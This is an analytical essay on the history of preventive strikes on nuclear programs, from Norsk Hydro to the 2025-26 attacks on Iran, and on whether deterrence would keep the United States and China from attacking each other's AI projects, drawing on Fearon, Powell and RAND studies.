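# Whether the Record of Preventive Strikes on Weak States Generalizes to AI Competition

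## What the dispute is about and which programs have been struck

A preventive strike is a limited attack meant to stop or delay a capability that a rival may acquire later, carried out when the rival is not about to attack. The best-known examples concern nuclear programs. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. Nobody has bombed the nuclear program of the United States, the Soviet Union or China, although American officials considered striking the Soviet and Chinese programs and Soviet officials considered striking China's.

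People now use that history as evidence in a dispute about artificial intelligence. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and some analysts believe that the first country to build AI well beyond human ability could gain lasting power over the other. A government that believed this, and thought it was losing the race, would have a motive to attack its rival's laboratories or data centers. People disagree about whether it would do so, and about how much the bombing of reactors in Iraq and Syria can help answer that question.

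### The terms

A preemptive strike is an attack by a state that believes its rival is about to attack. People easily confuse it with a preventive strike because governments that strike preventively usually speak of self-defense. Patrick Sullivan, the American colonel who directs the Modern War Institute at West Point, draws on the political scientist Scott Silverstone to explain why the difference matters to other governments. They tend to accept preemption as a last resort, since no state has to wait for an imminent attack. A preventive attacker still had time to try alternatives to force, so other states may come to see it as untrustworthy or as a threat to themselves.

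There is hardly any moment when a purely preemptive strike on a nuclear program makes sense. Once the rival has a working weapon, a failed attack may bring nuclear retaliation. Sullivan considers a slightly earlier point, when the rival is weeks or months from having enough weapons-grade material to test a bomb, but doubts that intelligence services could often identify that point with the certainty the decision requires. An attacker who wants to be safe therefore strikes early, sometimes so early that the target is a civilian energy program. Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor was preventive. Israel called it self-defense because the reactor was about to start running, but starting a reactor is not an attack.

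An operation can also become too large to be called a "strike." A preventive war is one that a state launches to avoid fighting or bargaining later from a weaker position. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 fits that description much better than it fits "limited attack."

Great powers are the few states with the strongest militaries and economies of their time. Since 1945 these have mainly been the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China. In 1942 Germany was also one. A nonnuclear state is one that has no nuclear weapons when another state attacks it or considers doing so, even if it builds them later. The Soviet Union was thus a nonnuclear great power until its first nuclear test in 1949.

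A state has a secure second strike when it can absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. States achieve this by putting warheads on submarines, on mobile launchers or in so many hardened silos that no attacker can expect to destroy them all at once. A state with a handful of bombs at one or two known sites lacks this ability, so a rival might hope to disarm it. The United States and Russia have had secure second strikes for decades. China's small early arsenal was much more vulnerable than its present one.

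Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither definition includes military power. The concept that connects them to it is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. A country with AGI might get such a lead through faster weapons research, cyber operations that disable an opponent's forces, or some route nobody has described. It might also fail to get one if a rival caught up within months or still had a working nuclear deterrent. Whether a state would strike depends on whether its leaders believe at the time that a rival could gain such a lead.

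### The two arguments

Those who expect restraint treat past strikes on nuclear programs as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. They argue that states have attacked such programs several times, but never to stop the weapons program of a nuclear-armed great power, and they attribute this restraint to fear of nuclear retaliation. They think the same fear would protect an AI project on American or Chinese soil, because either state could respond to an attack on a data center with the nuclear weapons that have so far protected its reactors and missile plants. They conclude that a strike on such a project is unlikely.

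The opposing side agrees that no such strike has happened but disputes what this implies. The cases are few, and states mostly bombed programs they could hit at little risk, so we can learn little from the record about what leaders will do when the risk is high. How much risk leaders will accept also depends on what they expect to lose by not striking. If they came to think that a rival's AGI would decide their country's fate, they might accept risks that their predecessors refused when the issue was a few more warheads. On this view, past restraint is weak evidence about AI, and a strike is a real possibility. Some proposals rely on that possibility, including Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

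Both sides rely on a short summary of the historical record, usually something like "states have only struck weak, nonnuclear countries." That summary is roughly right but has several errors that affect the argument.

### The attacks since 1942

A survey by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann covers the ground up to 2007. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone attacked nuclear facilities or materials in a nonnuclear state. The total depends on whether one counts each raid or each campaign, and political scientists who test the record statistically have to settle such questions first. Cyberattacks and the killing of scientists, both of which Israel has used against Iran, are a different kind of act and do not enter the count. Neither do Russia's attacks on the Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia sites in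 Ukraine, which belonged to no weapons program. Grouped mostly by campaign, and with the later cases added, the attacks are these:

| Date | Attacker | Target | Did the target state have nuclear weapons? | Was a war already under way? | What the attacker suffered in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain, the United States, Norwegian commandos | Norsk Hydro heavy water plant, German-occupied Norway | No | Yes, the Second World War | 41 men dead in the failed glider raid of 1942 |
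| September 1980 | Iran | Osiraq reactor, Iraq | No | Yes, the Iran–Iraq War | Nothing distinct from the war |
| June 1981 | Israel | Osiraq reactor, Iraq | No | No fighting between the two | No aircraft lost; UN condemnation; a temporary American hold on four F-16s |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran, under construction | No | Yes, the Iran–Iraq War | Nothing distinct from the war |
| January–February 1991 | United States and allies | Tuwaitha and other sites, Iraq | No | Yes, the Gulf War | Aircraft losses and Scud missile attacks, as part of the war |
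| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona reactor, Israel | Yes | Yes, though Israel was not fighting | No Israeli retaliation |
| January 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | No | No, but clashes continued after the 1991 ceasefire | No losses |
| December 1998 | United States, Britain | Plant with machine tools for centrifuges, Iraq | No | No, but clashes continued | No losses; Iraq kept UN inspectors out until 2002 |
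| September 2007 | Israel | al Kibar reactor, Syria | No | No | No losses; little condemnation |
| October 2024 | Israel | Research building at Parchin, Iran, by Israeli and American accounts | No | The two had been trading missile and air strikes | No direct Iranian attack until June 2025 |
| June 2025 | Israel | Natanz, Isfahan, Arak and Tehran, Iran | No | No, the attack began a twelve-day war | Missile salvos that killed about 30 people in Israel |
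| June 2025 | United States | Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, Iran | No | Yes, between Israel and Iran | Missiles fired at an American air base in Qatar, with no deaths |
| From February 2026 | United States, Israel | Natanz, within a much wider campaign | No | No, the attack began a war | 13 American and 26 Israeli dead by mid-June; damaged bases; an oil shock |
| March 2026 | Iran | Towns near the Dimona reactor, Israel | Yes | Yes | The war went on; no nuclear response |

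The column on war matters as much as the one on nuclear weapons. When two states are already fighting, an attacker that raids a reactor loses some aircraft and crews but little else, because the enemy is already doing what it can to hurt the attacker. The Allied attacks on Norsk Hydro are the clearest example, since the Allies were already at war with Germany and did not have to consider whether the attacks would provoke it. The plant made heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and the Allies believed it was the main chokepoint of the German bomb program. Two gliders carrying British commandos to the plant crashed in 1942, and the Germans executed the survivors. Norwegian commandos blew up the production cells in February 1943 and escaped. That November Allied bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on the site and set production back by a few months, according to Fuhrmann, and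 in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying away the remaining heavy water.

Iran and Iraq bombed each other's nuclear sites during their war in the 1980s. Iranian F-4 jets hit Iraq's Osiraq reactor eight days after Iraq invaded, on their way home from another bombing raid, and did minor damage. Historians still dispute whether the pilots had planned the attack. Iraq began bombing Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr in March 1984 and returned several times. Fuhrmann places those raids in a broader Iraqi campaign against economic and industrial targets, so it is doubtful that they were preventive strikes.

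In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States intended to destroy an Iraqi weapons program and flew freely over Iraq for weeks, but it failed to hit much of the program. Many bombs missed their targets, and some facilities survived because American planners did not know that they existed or where they were. The two later attacks on Iraq were smaller. In January 1993, the US Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah plant to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspectors, and Fuhrmann judges that the strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium. The stated aim of the four-day bombing in December 1998 was to degrade Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, but it apparently hit only one site relevant to a nuclear program.

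Fuhrmann finds only two raids up to 2007 that fit the popular picture of a preventive strike, in which aircraft attack without warning, destroy one building and leave. Israel carried out both. Its 1981 raid on Osiraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Israel lost no aircraft. The consequences for Israel were diplomatic. The Security Council condemned the raid, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, cut off technical assistance to Israel. Washington delayed a delivery of fighter jets but warned other states not to expel Israel from UN bodies. Libya wanted to retaliate by raiding Israel's reactor at Dimona, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was interested. Few leaders complained after Israel bombed al Kibar in 2007, and Syria bulldozed the ruins.

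Both raids could be carried out with such limited consequences because each target was a single chokepoint in a program still far from a weapon. The consequences were not the same for every government, though. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb al Kibar, and George W. Bush declined. Fuhrmann quotes Bush's memoir: "The Air Force could destroy the target, no sweat." Bush was worried about the reaction to an attack on a sovereign state without warning or announced justification. Syria was a weak, nonnuclear state with almost no means of hitting back, so nuclear retaliation is plainly not the only thing that has deterred governments from striking.

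The Osiraq raid also had a harmful effect that took years to appear. Sullivan reports that evidence from after the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows Saddam responded to the raid by starting a real weapons program, where none had existed before. He committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, and by 1987 the work had moved on to making material for a bomb. On this reading, Israel destroyed a reactor under IAEA safeguards and prompted a secret program that might have succeeded had Iraq not invaded Kuwait and brought on the war of 1991. Fuhrmann is more reserved and describes the raid's wider effect as still under debate. It is hard to know what Saddam would have done with an intact Osiraq.

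### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The recent strikes on Iran did not fit the earlier pattern, in which states bombed nuclear programs either during an ongoing war or when the target could do little in response. Iran had several dispersed facilities, some of them deep underground, a large stock of ballistic missiles, armed allies in the region and a position on the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Fuhrmann, writing while Barack Obama was president, warned that American officials considering bombing Iran had to reckon with the possible closure of the strait.

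Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025. Within a week the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025) listed damage at nuclear-related sites in Arak, Isfahan, Natanz and Tehran. On June 22 the United States joined the attack and hit Isfahan, Natanz and the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities throughout the twelve-day war. One salvo damaged about nine in ten buildings of the Weizmann Institute of Science, a leading research center south of Tel Aviv. The United States suffered little in return, since Iran retaliated against it only with missiles fired at the Al Udeid air base in Qatar, and they killed no one.

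It was never clear how much the strikes achieved. The day after the American strikes, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that bombs had directly hit Fordow but that nobody could determine the damage inside the enrichment halls with certainty. American officials said the program had been delayed by around two years, while the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months in a leaked assessment. President Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated the program, but in February 2026, eight months after the strikes, he said that Iran had restarted it.

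On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, with hundreds of air strikes across the country on the first day. The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. American aims included stopping an Iranian bomb and changing the regime, and the nuclear program was a small part of the target list. By March 3 the IAEA had confirmed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz, according to the Washington Examiner's *UN nuclear watchdog says Iran nuclear site damaged in strikes* (2026). Natanz was attacked again on March 21. *Timeline* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, attributes that attack to both the United States and Israel, but Israel's military denied responsibility.

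This time Iran did substantial harm to its attackers. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases around the Persian Gulf, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, as Fuhrmann had warned it might. The New York Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026) added up the damage as of June 19, when a preliminary peace deal seemed to have ended the fighting. Iran and its allies had killed 13 American service members and 26 Israelis, and had damaged more than a dozen American bases, a radar aircraft and the US embassy compound in Riyadh. In May, a Pentagon official had put military spending at about $29 billion, not counting repairs to the bases. Moody's Analytics estimated that the war had cost American taxpayers and consumers at least $132 billion, including the effects of higher prices and interest rates. Crude oil had reached about $120 a barrel in March. More than 3,000 Iranians were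 reported killed.

Those totals are out of date because the deal did not hold. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) traces the collapse in July to Iranian attacks on merchant ships in the strait and American strikes in reply. *Iran retaliates after US strikes*, by Cohen, Tawfeeq and colleagues (2026) for CNN, reports a further exchange at the start of September. The only later count of American deaths, 21 to 23 by October 9, comes from a less established source, MilitarySpend's *Iran War Casualties* (2026). By November the Pentagon had raised its estimate of its own spending to $48.3 billion, and the president's party had lost control of Congress, a result many observers tied partly to the war's effect on prices.

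The bombing of Natanz accounts for only part of this harm. The attackers had also killed Iran's head of state and said they hoped to see its government fall, and a regime in that position has little reason to hold back. By the summer the two sides were fighting mainly over shipping. In June 2025, American forces bombed three nuclear sites for about 25 minutes and Iran's reply killed nobody, which also suggests that strikes on nuclear sites alone don't explain the harm in 2026. Still, the 2026 war shows that a great power will attack a nonnuclear state that can hurt it badly by conventional means, and will keep fighting after it has been hurt. That weakens the claim that states only strike programs when doing so brings them little harm. The war is not evidence of what states would do if they faced nuclear retaliation, because Iran could not threaten it.

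The benefit of the strikes on Iran remains as uncertain as it was in 2025. In November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, according to Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran's nuclear program* (2026). The offer suggests that the US government does not fully know what its bombs left behind.

### Where "only weak, nonnuclear states" goes wrong

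"Weak" is the less accurate adjective in "preventive strikes on weak states." Nazi Germany was a great power, and the strongest military power in Europe, when the Allies attacked the Norsk Hydro plant. The attack is a poor precedent for a peacetime strike, because the war was three years old and the plant was in an occupied country. But it does show that being a great power does not by itself protect a program. Germany had no bomb and had already turned its full conventional strength against Britain, so the British had no further retaliation to fear from a raid.

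Iran and Iraq each bombed the other's reactor during an eight-year war that ended close to a draw, so neither was weak relative to the other. "Weak" does describe the states struck in the Israeli raids on Osiraq and al Kibar and in the American attacks on Iraq after 1991. It describes Iran in 2026 only if Iran is compared with the full strength of the United States.

"Nonnuclear" has held up better, with two exceptions, both attempts to hit Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in the Negev desert. Israel had probably built its first nuclear weapons by 1967, with plutonium from the reactor there. During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired Scud missiles at the reactor. Fuhrmann notes that they did not come close. Israel, under American pressure to stay out of the war, did not respond. On March 21, 2026, hours after the second attack on Natanz, Iranian missiles got through Israeli air defenses and hit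 two towns, injuring 64 people in Dimona and about 116 in Arad, according to Michigan Public's *Trump threatens to 'obliterate' Iran's power plants* (2026). Iran said its target was the research center, where the IAEA had no indication of damage. CBS News' *2 Iranian strikes on towns near Israel's main nuclear research center* (2026) described the attack as the first in the war to target the site.

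Two nonnuclear states have fired missiles at the heart of a nuclear-armed state's weapons program without meeting a nuclear response, which counts against the view that a nuclear arsenal puts such sites out of bounds. Still, the cases differ considerably from the one that matters for AI. Israel is not a great power. Iraq and Iran were both under heavy bombardment when they fired, and had less to lose than a government at peace. Neither was trying to keep Israel from acquiring a capability, since Israel had had the bomb for decades. Iraq wanted to draw Israel into the war and split the coalition fighting Iraq, and Iran was retaliating for the attack on Natanz. The missiles also missed, and nobody knows what Israel would have done if one had breached the reactor.

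Egypt planned a strike of this kind against Dimona in 1967, and India planned one against Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but both dropped their plans.

Whether an attack counts as preventive also depends on its purpose. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers at bases deep inside Russia, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. A nonnuclear state had damaged part of the nuclear forces of a great power with a secure second strike, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. The raid was not preventive, because Ukraine was hitting the aircraft that launched missiles at its cities in a war Russia had started. But it rules out any version of the regularity in which no one dares to attack a great power's nuclear forces.

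The targets had more in common than the lack of a bomb. Fuhrmann finds that all the nonnuclear states attacked were undemocratic, although several democracies built or considered building nuclear weapons in the same decades. Most of the targets also had a history of violent conflict with the attacker. Fuhrmann contrasts them with Algeria, which Israel left alone. Algeria may have wanted the bomb and was on poor terms with Israel, but had never fought a major war against it. Since 1945, attacks have damaged the nuclear programs of only Iraq, Syria and Iran.

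Possession of nuclear weapons also does not neatly separate the great powers from other states. The Soviet Union before 1949 and China before 1964 had weapons programs but no weapons, and no one struck either of them in those years. A rule about nuclear-armed states does not explain that restraint.

With these corrections, the pattern comes down to two claims. Every attack known to have damaged a nuclear weapons program, or a facility the attacker believed was part of one, targeted a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. No state has carried out an armed attack on a nuclear-armed great power to stop or delay its weapons program.

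## The case that the costs that protected great powers will protect their AI projects

People who expect restraint argue that leaders made the same calculation whether they attacked or held back, comparing what they would lose if a rival's program succeeded with what they would lose by attacking it. A count of raids alone would be a weak basis for a forecast about AI, but if they are right, the small number of cases matters less, because leaders would make the same calculation about a data center.

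### Why a state might attack a rival that is getting stronger

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree about their relative strength should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that they sometimes fail because of a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Both might be better off if someone could enforce such a promise, but no authority above them can.

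In Fearon's model, two states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, over and over again. State A is getting stronger. In each period A demands a share, and state B either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins the war decides the division from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and p₂, which is higher, in every later one. B can foresee that from the second period on, A will demand so much that B only just prefers giving in to fighting. The most A can do to keep the peace in the first period is to let B have everything in dispute for that one period. B attacks anyway if

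δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is B's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the states give the next period relative to the present one. Roughly, B attacks if it expects to lose too much military power relative to its cost of war.

Suppose δ is 0.9, A now has a 0.5 chance of winning, and war would cost B one period's worth of everything in dispute (c = 1). If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.6, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks. If it will rise only to 0.55, the left side is slightly below zero, so B accepts its decline.

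A declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because, as Fearon writes, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. Chinese leaders would have this motive if they expected to have to give way to an American government with AGI on Taiwan, trade and other disputes, even if they didn't think it would attack them.

Fearon's main example is the First World War. German leaders ran a serious risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised to leave Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans alone, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, though he doesn't think it produced the war by itself. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon cites, went further and claimed that every war between the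 great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Great powers have therefore fought over shifts in power before, and anyone who expects restraint today has to explain what changed. The usual answer is that nuclear weapons raised the cost of war.

### How high the cost has to be

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) works out how the cost of war limits the commitment problem. War destroys some of what two states are fighting over, so the amounts each could secure by fighting add up to less than the whole. Powell calls the difference the bargaining surplus, which the states save by staying at peace. War follows when power shifts by more than this surplus in a single period.

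The condition simplifies for states that care about the future almost as much as the present. Let d be the fraction of the disputed goods that war would destroy, and Δ the coming rise in the rival's chance of winning. The declining state attacks if Δ(1 − d) > d. The table gives the smallest rise that would make war worthwhile.

| Share of the disputed goods that war would destroy | Rise in the rival's chance of winning that would justify war |
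|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11 percentage points |
| 25% | More than 33 percentage points |
| 33% | More than 50 percentage points |
| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

The last row closely matches the situation that people who expect restraint have in mind. A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy far more than half of anything they might fight over. If attacking the other's AI project were sure to start such a war, no shift in power could be large enough to justify the attack.

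That result assumes that the weaker state still keeps part of the disputed goods after the shift, because it can still make war very damaging for the stronger one. If AGI allowed the stronger state to disarm its rival with little harm to itself, the rival would lose that leverage, and fighting early could make sense even if the war were terrible. Fearon has since argued, in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence. The case for restraint depends on this being true, or at least on leaders believing it.

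Speed matters too, because Powell's condition compares the surplus with the shift in one period, not with the total shift over many years. If a country gained an enormous advantage from AI over two decades, its rival might never be better off attacking than waiting, but it could be if the country gained the same advantage in one year.

### What rivals know about each other

In Fearon's model and Powell's version of it, power shifts on its own, for example through economic growth. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro consider shifts that a state causes by investing in weapons. A rival has reason to attack only if the shift would outweigh the cost of a preventive war. If it would, and the rival can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the investment and peace holds. The danger comes from investment that a state can hide. Its rival may then attack on ambiguous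 evidence and may hit a country that was not arming at all. Debs and Monteiro interpret the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way.

By this reasoning, a nuclear-armed great power has little need to hide its AI projects, because a rival would lose more from a preventive war than from the shift in power. American and Chinese companies build enormous data centers openly. This fits the case for restraint, but it would also make sense if neither government yet thinks that AGI would decide its fate.

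Uncertainty about how much power will shift, unlike uncertainty about whether a rival is arming, may make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a study that combines a formal model with tests on past power shifts and wars, concludes that earlier models predict too much war because they ignore this kind of uncertainty. States keep revising their estimates, so an apparent window of opportunity threatens peace less than those models imply. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time, with nobody sure how large a lead is or how long it will last. A government in that position has weaker reasons to do anything drastic.

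A declining state may also be unsure whether its rival means it harm. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that can respond to this doubt with limited containment short of war. Containment makes it less worthwhile for the rising state to fake good intentions, so its cooperation becomes better evidence of its intentions. In the model, preventive war is then rational only when the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. This gives the case for restraint only limited support, because many officials in Washington and Beijing already believe that their countries' goals are largely incompatible.

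### A rule for when to strike

These models are about war, but an attack on an AI project might be a limited strike that does not lead to a war. A simple rule covers that case. If a state holds back and its rival's program succeeds, the state suffers a loss L, which represents the stakes. If it strikes, it has a probability p of stopping the program and avoiding that loss. It pays a direct cost C, which includes lost aircraft, conventional retaliation and diplomatic penalties. There is also a probability q that the rival responds with nuclear weapons, which would cause a loss N. The state does better by striking if

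pL > C + qN

In this example, the strike has a 70 percent chance of success, the stakes are 10, the direct cost is 1 and the loss from nuclear retaliation is 100. Only the proportions among the last three numbers matter. Nuclear retaliation is ten times as bad as the success of the rival's program.

| | Weak, nonnuclear target (q = 0) | Nuclear-armed target (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit, pL | 7 | 7 |
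| Direct cost, C | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss from nuclear retaliation, qN | 0 | 10 |
| Total expected cost | 1 | 11 |
| Decision | Strike | Refrain |

The attacker wants to stop both programs equally, and a strike is equally likely to work against either. Only the chance of nuclear retaliation differs. Leaders who left a great power alone may therefore have cared as much about its program as Israel cared about Iraq's. The great power also does not have to make retaliation certain, because with these numbers the attacker holds back whenever the chance of retaliation is above 6 percent.

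The rule is also consistent with the 2026 war with Iran. When nuclear retaliation is impossible, the direct cost can rise to almost 7 before the attacker should hold back, so a great power may accept heavy conventional losses. The rule is consistent with raids made during a war too, because C and q include only the harm that the strike adds.

This fit is not strong evidence for the rule, because someone who chooses the numbers afterward can make the rule agree with almost any decision. Bush's refusal to bomb al Kibar looks like an exception, but raising the diplomatic part of C or lowering L would make the rule fit it. A proper test needs evidence of what leaders thought at the time about retaliation and the stakes. Some of that evidence exists for the American and Soviet decisions of the Cold War.

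The rule makes striking look more attractive than it is because it assumes that a successful strike ends a program and that the program would succeed if nobody attacked it. Many strikes have only delayed a program. Nuclear programs also often fail without outside help, and a bet on AGI might fail too.

### Why an AI project has no undefended early stage

Israel bombed the reactors in Iraq and Syria before either program had produced a bomb that could protect it. Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, notes that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke a preventive response when it crosses an important military threshold, and gives the nuclear threshold as the clearest example.

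The United States and China have long had nuclear weapons, which protect an American or Chinese AI project from its first day. Striking early therefore does not reduce an attacker's risk of nuclear retaliation. People who expect restraint can fairly say that in this respect an AI project is better protected than any reactor that states have bombed.

But an arsenal protects a project only if the attacker thinks its owner might use it. A government might well doubt that its rival would start a nuclear war over a damaged data center, but in the example above, even a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war is enough to justify restraint. That chance includes the possibility that the victim retaliates with conventional missiles and the fighting escalates to nuclear war.

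### What Burdette and Demelash conclude about AGI

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash have applied this theory to AI in the most detail, in a working paper for RAND, an American research organization. They published it in 2025 as *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and later revised it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states to use force to secure its advantages for themselves or deny them to others.

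The revised paper identifies four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The first is the character of the expected shift in the balance of power, including its size and speed. The second is how effective the available ways of preventing the shift are, and the third is what they cost. The fourth is whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, which includes expecting that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without going to war.

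These variables correspond closely to the terms of the strike rule. The effectiveness of an attack is p, and its costs are C and qN. The expected shift in power and the perceived inevitability of conflict both affect L, since a rival's gain in power is a loss only to the extent that the rival will use it against you. Britain, for example, does not consider bombing American data centers, even though American AI may leave it far behind.

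According to Burdette and Demelash, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to build it will keep its lead. Clark explains that slow diffusion of AI through the economy and the armed forces would reduce the danger because a country that was behind could still hope to catch up, which is also Powell's point about speed. Burdette and Demelash also recommend making attacks harder by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that progress toward AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

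They then work through three scenarios in which pressure to act preventively might lead to war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find an attack relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

That comparison is surprising, because most discussion of the subject, including the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is about a country that is behind attacking the leader. The strike rule suggests some reasons for it. A country that already has AGI knows much better what a rival would gain from it, so its estimate of L is less speculative than the forecast a country that is behind has to act on. It also faces a weaker opponent, and may have better ways to find and disable the rival's project and better defenses against retaliation.

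The history of strikes on nuclear programs supports the same conclusion. Since 1945, every attack on such a program outside an ongoing war has come from a state that already had nuclear weapons. When Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, it was protecting a regional monopoly. But the United States had a worldwide nuclear monopoly until 1949 and did not use force to keep it. Israel also faced no threat of nuclear retaliation for its raids, whereas a country that struck China or Russia to protect an AGI monopoly would.

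The finding that the risk is low in absolute terms supports the view that a strike is unlikely, but it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility. A 3 percent chance of war between the United States and China would be low by most standards and still be one of the greatest dangers in the world.

### Why a motive is not enough

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed a chapter to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that discussions of AI and war concentrate too much on motives. In his view, competition over AI will cause more wars only if AI gives leaders new reasons to want to use force, for example through fear or overconfidence, and deterrence also fails, so that they decide to use force despite the likely consequences. Mueller and three RAND colleagues, including Burdette, had written about the motives in a July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Six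 Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't."

Mueller is optimistic because deterrence usually works. Governments are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war, particularly in the past 80 years. Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Wars between great powers should remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how much they would cost.

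The motive may also be weaker than people assume. China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy what they can through espionage, and use the technology more effectively. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. In either case, L would be much smaller for them than talk of a race suggests.

Mueller describes three ways governments can also strengthen deterrence. Hiding, hardening and duplicating AI facilities makes an attack less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this approach into a plan for getting safely through the transition to AGI, whoever is ahead. Threats of retaliation increase the harm a rival expects to suffer if it attacks. Reassurance, for example through shared technology or greater openness,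 reduces what the rival expects to lose if it does nothing. Reassurance can also work in Fearon's model, where a rising state may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength if that prevents an attack.

Threatened retaliation has to be severe to deter an attack on an AI project. Mueller points out that a country losing the race might welcome an exchange that damaged both sides' AI industries, because the leader would lose more. Retaliation therefore has to extend beyond AI, but a threat to escalate like that is harder to believe. Nuclear weapons partly solve this problem, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons do much to discourage large attacks, and that crippling American AI by physical force would take a large attack because the industry is so extensive.

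These costs do less to discourage small attacks. Below some level, an attack would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though neither side can be sure in advance where that level is. A cyberattack or an act of sabotage might fall below it, and the attacker might hope to go unidentified. Suppose such an operation has a 5 percent chance of stopping the rival's program, takes resources worth 0.1, and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear retaliation. With the stakes and the nuclear loss unchanged, the expected gain is 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.2, so the state goes ahead. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve little, but an attack that risks little doesn't need to achieve much to be worthwhile. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger for missiles and bombs than for sabotage.

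### When the same rule would lead to a strike

The argument has a gap even for missiles and bombs. Leaders who follow the same rule for decades will behave the same way only if the costs and benefits they weigh stay within a certain range. A driver who always weighs the time saved against the risk of a crash will keep to the speed limit on an ordinary day but break it with a dying passenger in the back seat.

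In the example of the nuclear-armed target, a better chance of success would not change the decision, because even a strike certain to work would bring a benefit of 10 at a cost of 11. The state would strike if the stakes, L, rose from 10 to 16 and nothing else changed, because the benefit would then be 11.2. It would also strike if the stakes stayed at 10 but the chance of nuclear retaliation fell to 5 percent.

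This is why people can start from the same theory and reach opposite forecasts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's 1995 paper to argue that the risk of war is significant in the period before one country builds superintelligence. (The essay uses "preemptive" to mean preventive.) Burdette and Demelash use the same theory but think war is unlikely. However, they write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believed both that a rival's AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of an enemy bent on destroying them, and that they could prevent this by force without starting a general war.

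That description consists entirely of beliefs, which can change faster than arsenals. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but acknowledges that the American government has less influence over such expectations than companies that need to attract investors. Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the collection that includes Mueller's, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Fear of nuclear war might not restrain that state, because waiting would seem to leave it defenseless.

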